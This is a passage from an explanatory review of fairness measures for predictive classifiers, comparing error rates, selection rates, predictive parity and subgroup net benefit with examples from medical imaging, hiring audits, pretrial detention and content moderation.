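*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study, also found gaps in a newer model trained on both images and text. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's false positive rate for "no finding" differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, but age differences in disease could account for some of it.

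Having radiologists label the test images avoids the errors of automatic labelling. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, also from 2025, compared nine models on 814 patients whose X-rays radiologists had scored. The most accurate model was the only one with no detected bias in its agreement with the radiologists. The second most accurate model had a detected bias by that measure but not by two measures based on error rates, so better labels did not remove the need to choose a measure.

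### Hiring data with biased labels

In hiring, researchers can get evidence about biased labels from an audit study, in which they send employers fictitious applications and randomly vary a characteristic such as age. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier audit study with 40,208 résumés sent to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. The résumés were comparable by design, so without age discrimination the two rates should have been about equal.

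Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to predict callbacks and had them select the top 16% of applicants. To make the classifiers fairer, they used a common remedy, equalising base rates in the training data, by randomly deleting older applicants without a callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then tested the classifiers on employers' original decisions and on a "repaired" version of those decisions.

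To repair the labels, they estimated how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The table gives the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, in percentage points. A positive number means that, among applicants who did not merit a callback according to the labels, the classifier favours the younger ones.

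| Random forest trained on | Tested on | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Original labels | 3.8 |
| Data with equalised base rates | Original labels | −3.1 |
| Data with equalised base rates | Repaired labels | 4.2 |
| Repaired data | Repaired labels | 1.7 |

Equalising the base rates seemed to have removed the discrimination, and even reversed it slightly, when measured with the original labels, but the same classifier still favoured younger applicants when measured with the repaired labels. A neural network trained in the same way had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired labels.

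Relabelling a few people can have a large effect on a group's false positive rate because it changes both the numerator and the denominator. In an example from the paper, each age group has 100 people without a callback, and the classifier wrongly selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 points. Suppose 20 of the younger applicants who got callbacks did not deserve them, and the classifier had selected 15 of these. The younger group's false positive rate rises to 45/120, or 37.5%. If 20 of the older applicants without callbacks deserved them, and the classifier had selected 15 of these, the older group's rate falls to 5/80, or 6.25%. Together, these changes widen the gap to 31 points.

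Sariola and colleagues also made the audit-study data more like ordinary hiring records. They removed applicants until 90% of the younger ones and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. The random forest trained with equalised base rates then had a gap of −8 points on the original labels and 14.5 on the repaired ones. For the neural network, the figures were −11 and 27.

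The audit study is strong evidence that employers discriminated, but the repaired labels are less certain. The study shows roughly how many decisions need changing but not which ones, so Sariola and colleagues had to choose them with a model. Their algorithm, as printed, changes the labels of the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, which seems to contradict the stated aim of correcting decisions in which age was decisive. The classifiers were also weak, with an AUROC below 0.6 on the original data.

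Comparing selection rates across age groups would be a way to check the classifier without repaired labels. Because the study assigned age at random to comparable résumés, a classifier that ignores age should select about the same share of each group. In ordinary hiring records, unequal selection rates could also reflect real differences in qualifications.

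## Which measures suit which decisions?

A measure suits a decision if it reflects what the decision does to people. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) formalize this with an earlier method by Baumann and colleagues. They give each of the four possible results (flagged or not, with or without the outcome) a value for the person concerned, then average the values over all or part of a group. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the average over the whole group is the selection rate, and the average over people without the outcome is the false positive rate.

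Comparing selection rates means treating selection as equally good or bad for everyone selected. That is reasonable for a job offer. But a drug with severe side effects helps people who have the disease and harms people who don't, so two groups given the drug at equal rates could fare very differently.

### Equal error rates

The argument for equal error rates is that errors harm people. Someone who would have repaid a loan loses as much from a refusal whichever group they belong to, even if the bank's scores are right on average. Equalized odds gives people with the same outcome the same chance of a wrong decision, however common that outcome is in their group. The argument is strongest when the recorded outcomes are reliable and an error does about equal harm in every group.

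Equal error rates usually require different thresholds for different groups. Wilms and Heitz prove that any rule with the best possible trade-off between a decision-maker's goal and group fairness applies a threshold to each person's probability of the outcome, and the threshold can differ between groups. They note that the law may prohibit using different thresholds for different groups.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the first group has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. This pattern is typical, but Reich and Vijaykumar showed that calibrated scores can sometimes give equal error rates at one threshold. The accuracy lost by equalising error rates also varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that Rodolfa and colleagues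 usually found only a small loss when they adjusted decisions in criminal-justice, education and housing programmes.

### A common threshold and net benefit

With calibrated scores and a common threshold, people with the same estimated risk receive the same decision. The threshold can then be chosen based on the consequences of the decision. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) warns that if the scores are miscalibrated, the same score threshold corresponds to a different level of actual risk in each group.

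Net benefit measures whether the resulting decisions are worthwhile. For N people and a threshold t, it is:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 10% makes the last factor 1/9, so nine unnecessary interventions cancel out one necessary one. For the ADNEX tumour model, net benefit at this threshold is (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Giving all 894 women the advanced operation would score 0.43, and giving it to none would score 0. Compared with operating on everyone, using the model misses 20 malignant tumours but spares 296 women an unnecessary operation, which counts as much as 33 necessary operations at nine to one. Van Calster and colleagues received suggested thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% from clinicians in different countries, so they plot net benefit over the whole range on a graph called a decision curve.

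Net benefit can show whether a model is useful within a group, but its values are not comparable between groups, because its maximum is the group's base rate. At a threshold of 30%, the running example's classifier has a net benefit of 0.04 in A and 0.29 in B, despite equal sensitivity and specificity. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in both groups, even though the share of people who need help and don't get it is four times as large in B.

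Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by restoring a base-rate term that the usual formula omits:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete cure). The formula was applied to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, using data on 477,558 people in Britain. The treatment was a lifestyle programme for people with a predicted risk of at least 15%, and λ was 0.58. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people.

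| Group | Nobody treated | Using the model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

The model helped every group and narrowed the largest gap from 421 to 373. A version without ethnicity as a feature gave Asian people 32 fewer units of benefit because it underestimated their risk. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but did so by making both groups worse off. A tester who looked only at the gap would have approved of this policy.

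Pooling net benefit over groups can also mislead, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*. They examined SCORE2, a model of heart disease risk, as a guide to prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs at a threshold of 3%. Pooled net benefit was 0.0456 with the model and 0.0447 with treating everyone. Although the model's net benefit was 0.0035 higher for women, it was 0.0016 lower than that of treating everyone for men.

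The pooled figure counts a correctly treated man and a correctly treated woman equally, although the drugs reduced the risk of major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this, the model was still slightly better overall than treating everyone. Treating everyone would have been better if the drugs had been more than 2.16 times as effective in men as in women, but the estimated ratio was 1.87. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold to illustrate the conflict, and expect recalibrating the model to remove it.

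Predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups, is a poor substitute for a common threshold. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, predictive parity is common in predictive policing. Wilms and Heitz cite earlier work showing that the most useful rule with equal PPV can flag lower-risk people in a group while leaving higher-risk people in the same group unflagged. This perverse selection lowers the group's PPV to match the other group's.

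### Equal selection rates

Equal selection rates make sense when testers distrust the recorded outcomes and have good reason to think that the true base rates are equal. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* shows that demographic parity and equalized odds do not conflict when base rates are equal. If 20% of each group truly have the outcome, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups selects 24% of each. When base rates are equal, a gap in selection rates therefore means that error rates differ, even if biased labels hide the difference. Without evidence that base rates are equal, the gap could instead come from a difference in base rates.

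Who is selected also matters when places are scarce. Petersen and colleagues show that a score can be calibrated and have identical ROC curves in both groups, yet still give one group very few places. They suggest that a group's share of the places could match its share of the people with the outcome. In the running example, B has 17% of the people with the outcome but receives only 11% of the flags, because A has so many false positives. Equal selection rates would give B 5% of the flags, matching its share of the population. That would be fair if everyone had an equal claim to a place, but not if the places were meant for people with the outcome.

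Ranking can also disadvantage groups whose outcomes are harder to predict, because their scores tend to be less extreme and fewer of their members reach the top. Petersen and colleagues found this pattern in their depression data.

Changing who receives scarce places can have little effect on overall benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied a lung cancer model in a setting where only 3% of people could be scanned. Among the most efficient ways to allocate the scans, overall benefit varied by 0.8 units per 10,000 people, while benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2.

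### Does stability make a measure suitable?

Brzezinski and colleagues chose measures by how they behave on imbalanced data, regardless of the decision. They listed all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people among the eight confusion-matrix counts for two groups, and calculated the gap between the groups on six measures for each way. They then compared the distributions of these gaps at different overall base rates and group shares, each ranging from 1/28 to 27/28. The measures formed three pairs, and the two measures in each pair had the same properties.

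| Property of the gap | Accuracy, selection rate | Sensitivity, false positive rate | PPV, NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution at any overall base rate | No | No | No |
| Same distribution at any group share | No | Yes, except for undefined values | No |
| Many possible values at any imbalance | Yes | No | No |
| Distribution symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same distribution if the two outcomes swap frequencies | Yes | No | No |
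| Same distribution if the two groups swap sizes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearly constant chance of a zero gap | Yes | No | No |
| Undefined values | Only if a group is empty | Common at extreme base rates or group shares | Common at extreme group shares |

For example, if only one person in each group has the outcome, each group's sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, so the gap must be −100, 0 or 100 percentage points.

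Brzezinski and colleagues also trained six types of classifier to predict high income on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult census data, with sex as the group. They varied the overall base rate from 1% to 99% with equal numbers of women and men, then varied women's share over the same range with a base rate of 50%. For each setting, they randomly split the data into training and test sets 50 times.

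Gaps in accuracy and selection rate were the most stable as the base rate changed. The sensitivity gap became erratic when few people had high incomes, and the gap in false positive rates became erratic when few had low incomes. The PPV and NPV gaps were even less stable. Changing the share of women had little effect on any measure's stability. The paper concludes that accuracy and selection rate are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data, and that PPV and NPV are mainly suitable for fairly balanced data.

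This is useful evidence about small counts, but it doesn't show which measure suits a decision. The first analysis treats all possible sets of counts as equally likely, so a classifier that is wrong about everybody gets the same weight as one that is right about everybody. Equal weighting also makes accuracy and selection rate look equivalent, because swapping the false positive and true negative counts turns one measure into the other, and the analysis includes both versions. With a real classifier, the two measures can differ greatly. In the running example, the accuracy gap is 3 points and the selection-rate gap is 21.

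Brzezinski and colleagues defend equal weighting because it requires fewer assumptions about what counts as a good classifier. They accept that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often gaps are zero or undefined.

A different limitation of the Adult experiment is that women and men had the same base rate in every sample. The experiment shows that accuracy and selection-rate gaps are stable when the overall base rate changes, but it doesn't test whether they are stable when the groups' base rates differ. Such a difference changes both gaps even if the classifier's error rates are equal for both groups.

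A measure can also be stable because it barely changes when a classifier fails. When 1% of people had high incomes, a random forest classifier detected only 3% of them on average. A model that flags almost nobody has an accuracy near 99% and a selection rate near zero for both sexes, so the differences between the sexes on both measures are tiny. At that base rate, even a drop in one group's sensitivity from 80% to zero would lower its accuracy by only 0.8 points.

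Jourdan and colleagues also recommend selection-rate gaps for small datasets, based on their models that predict occupations from biographies. They estimate that in small samples the gap varies by about 0.01 for selection rate, 0.1 for sensitivity and 0.2 for PPV. They attribute this difference to selection rates being calculated from more people. However, in the smallest samples, the models labelled only about 41 of 3,000 people (1.4%) as surgeons, so a gap of 0.01 would be large relative to the rate itself. Jourdan and colleagues caution that stability is additional information and does not replace a measure's meaning.

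### Three requirements for comparing scores

Petersen and colleagues set three requirements for measures that compare how informative a risk score is for different groups:

- Separate measures should assess calibration and the ability to rank people, so that neither affects the other.
- The expected value should not depend on the size of the test sample.
- The value should be comparable between groups with different base rates.

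AUROC meets all three criteria as a measure of ranking. Ordinary expected calibration error fails the second, so Petersen and colleagues use a debiased version. The Brier score fails the first and third.

Accuracy and selection rate, the measures that Brzezinski and colleagues favour, also fail the third requirement. The two papers address different problems, so a measure can vary little from sample to sample and still be misleading when groups have different base rates. However, the three requirements are for judging a score, and someone who wants to know how many places each group received still needs the actual selection rates.

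### Screening, detention, hiring and moderation

The table applies these considerations to four decisions.

| Decision | Harmful error | Measure | Denominator | Effect of imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease screening | Missing a person who is ill | Sensitivity | People with the disease | A small or low-risk group has few cases |
| Pretrial detention | Detaining a person who would not reoffend | False positive rate | People who would not reoffend | A higher base rate leaves fewer people in the denominator |
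| Hiring | Rejecting a suitable applicant | Sensitivity, or selection rate if suitability is unknown | Suitable applicants, or all applicants | Small groups have very few suitable applicants |
| Content moderation | Removing a permitted post | False positive rate | Permitted posts | PPV varies with how common violations are |

In disease screening, if 1% of a group of 500 have the disease, sensitivity is estimated from only five people. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 people with the rarer outcome, which would require a group of 10,000 to 20,000 at this base rate. They also object to fixing a minimum sensitivity, such as 90%, because the risk threshold needed to reach it can vary greatly with specificity and the base rate. A sensitivity gap between groups is therefore a reason to check each group's net benefit and its calibration near the threshold,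 rather than to force the sensitivities to match.

Sutariya and Petersen found that the share of ill patients whom a chest X-ray model wrongly labeled "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. Black and white patients had similar ROC curves, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them. This suggests that the problem lay in the threshold or the scores' calibration, not in how well the model ranked patients. The test set deliberately included similar numbers of images for each disease and racial group, so it could not show how well calibrated the scores would be in the hospital's ordinary population.

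For pretrial detention, suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups await trial, and 50% of one group and 30% of the other would reoffend if released. If a court detains 100 people from each group who would not reoffend, the false positive rates are 20% and 14%, because the first group has 500 such people and the second has 700. The false positive rate tracks the harm to defendants, but courts also have to protect potential victims. To weigh the harm to each, courts need calibrated scores and a threshold that reflects how serious each error is. Neither false positive rates nor calibration can be measured reliably if police record one group's offences more often, or if the data leave out people who had no chance to reoffend because they were in jail.

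Very small groups can also account for most of the gap in error rates. In one of Narla's COMPAS models, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people reduced the equalized-odds gap from 100 percentage points to 29.6.

Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and their records often reflect past managers' choices instead of applicants' suitability. In that case, selection rates are a better starting point than sensitivity. If an employer selects 6 of 50 applicants from a small group, the selection rate is 12%, with a Wilson interval from 6% to 24%. An estimate of sensitivity would be even less certain if only ten of the 50 were suitable. But selection rates do not measure whether the employer chose the right people, so when testers have an independent assessment of suitability, they should also measure sensitivity.

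In hiring, the PPV gap can move in the opposite direction from the gaps in the other measures. When Jourdan and colleagues removed names and gendered words from biographies, their models labelled more women as surgeons and physicians. The sensitivity and selection-rate gaps moved in women's favour, but the PPV gap moved in men's favour. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which tests a hiring model, lists dependence on base rates as a limitation of predictive parity.

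Suppose a content moderation classifier screens a million posts from each of two groups of users, and 0.5% of the first group's posts and 2% of the second's break the rules. In each group, the classifier removes 80% of the posts that break the rules and 1% of the permitted posts. Its PPV is 29% for the first group and 62% for the second, although a permitted post is equally likely to be removed in either group. A platform that reviews only removed posts can calculate PPV but not the false positive rate, so it might wrongly conclude that the classifier treats the first group worse.

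To estimate the false positive rate, the platform must also label a random sample of the posts it left up. In a sample of 10,000 posts from the first group, about 9,950 would be permitted, which gives a false positive rate of 1% ± 0.2 points. But only about 50 would break the rules, so the interval for sensitivity would be ±11 points. To study missed abuse, the platform should group posts by whom they target instead of who wrote them.

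The ratio of the groups' false positive rates is also informative here. If the rates were 1% and 2%, the gap would be only one percentage point, but the second group would lose permitted posts at twice the rate of the first.

### What to report

A single measure can make a correction look like a success or a failure. On one dataset of students, Narla reduced the equalized-odds gap by 64% with a method that targeted it, but reduced the selection-rate gap by only 9% with a method that targeted that instead. On a medical dataset, the reductions were 12% and 81%. Testers can let readers check other measures by reporting:

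- **Counts:** the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each group, and how people entered the test data.
- **Base rates:** each group's base rate in the test data and in the population, with a source for the population figure.
- **Threshold:** the threshold and the reasons for it, with each group's net benefit compared with flagging everyone and flagging nobody.
- **Intervals:** a 95% interval for each group's result and for the gap. Petersen and colleagues would report only the groups' intervals, but readers can misjudge a gap from whether those overlap.
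- **Calibration curves:** a curve with intervals for each group, alongside AUROC, from test data that represent the population or that testers have weighted to match it.
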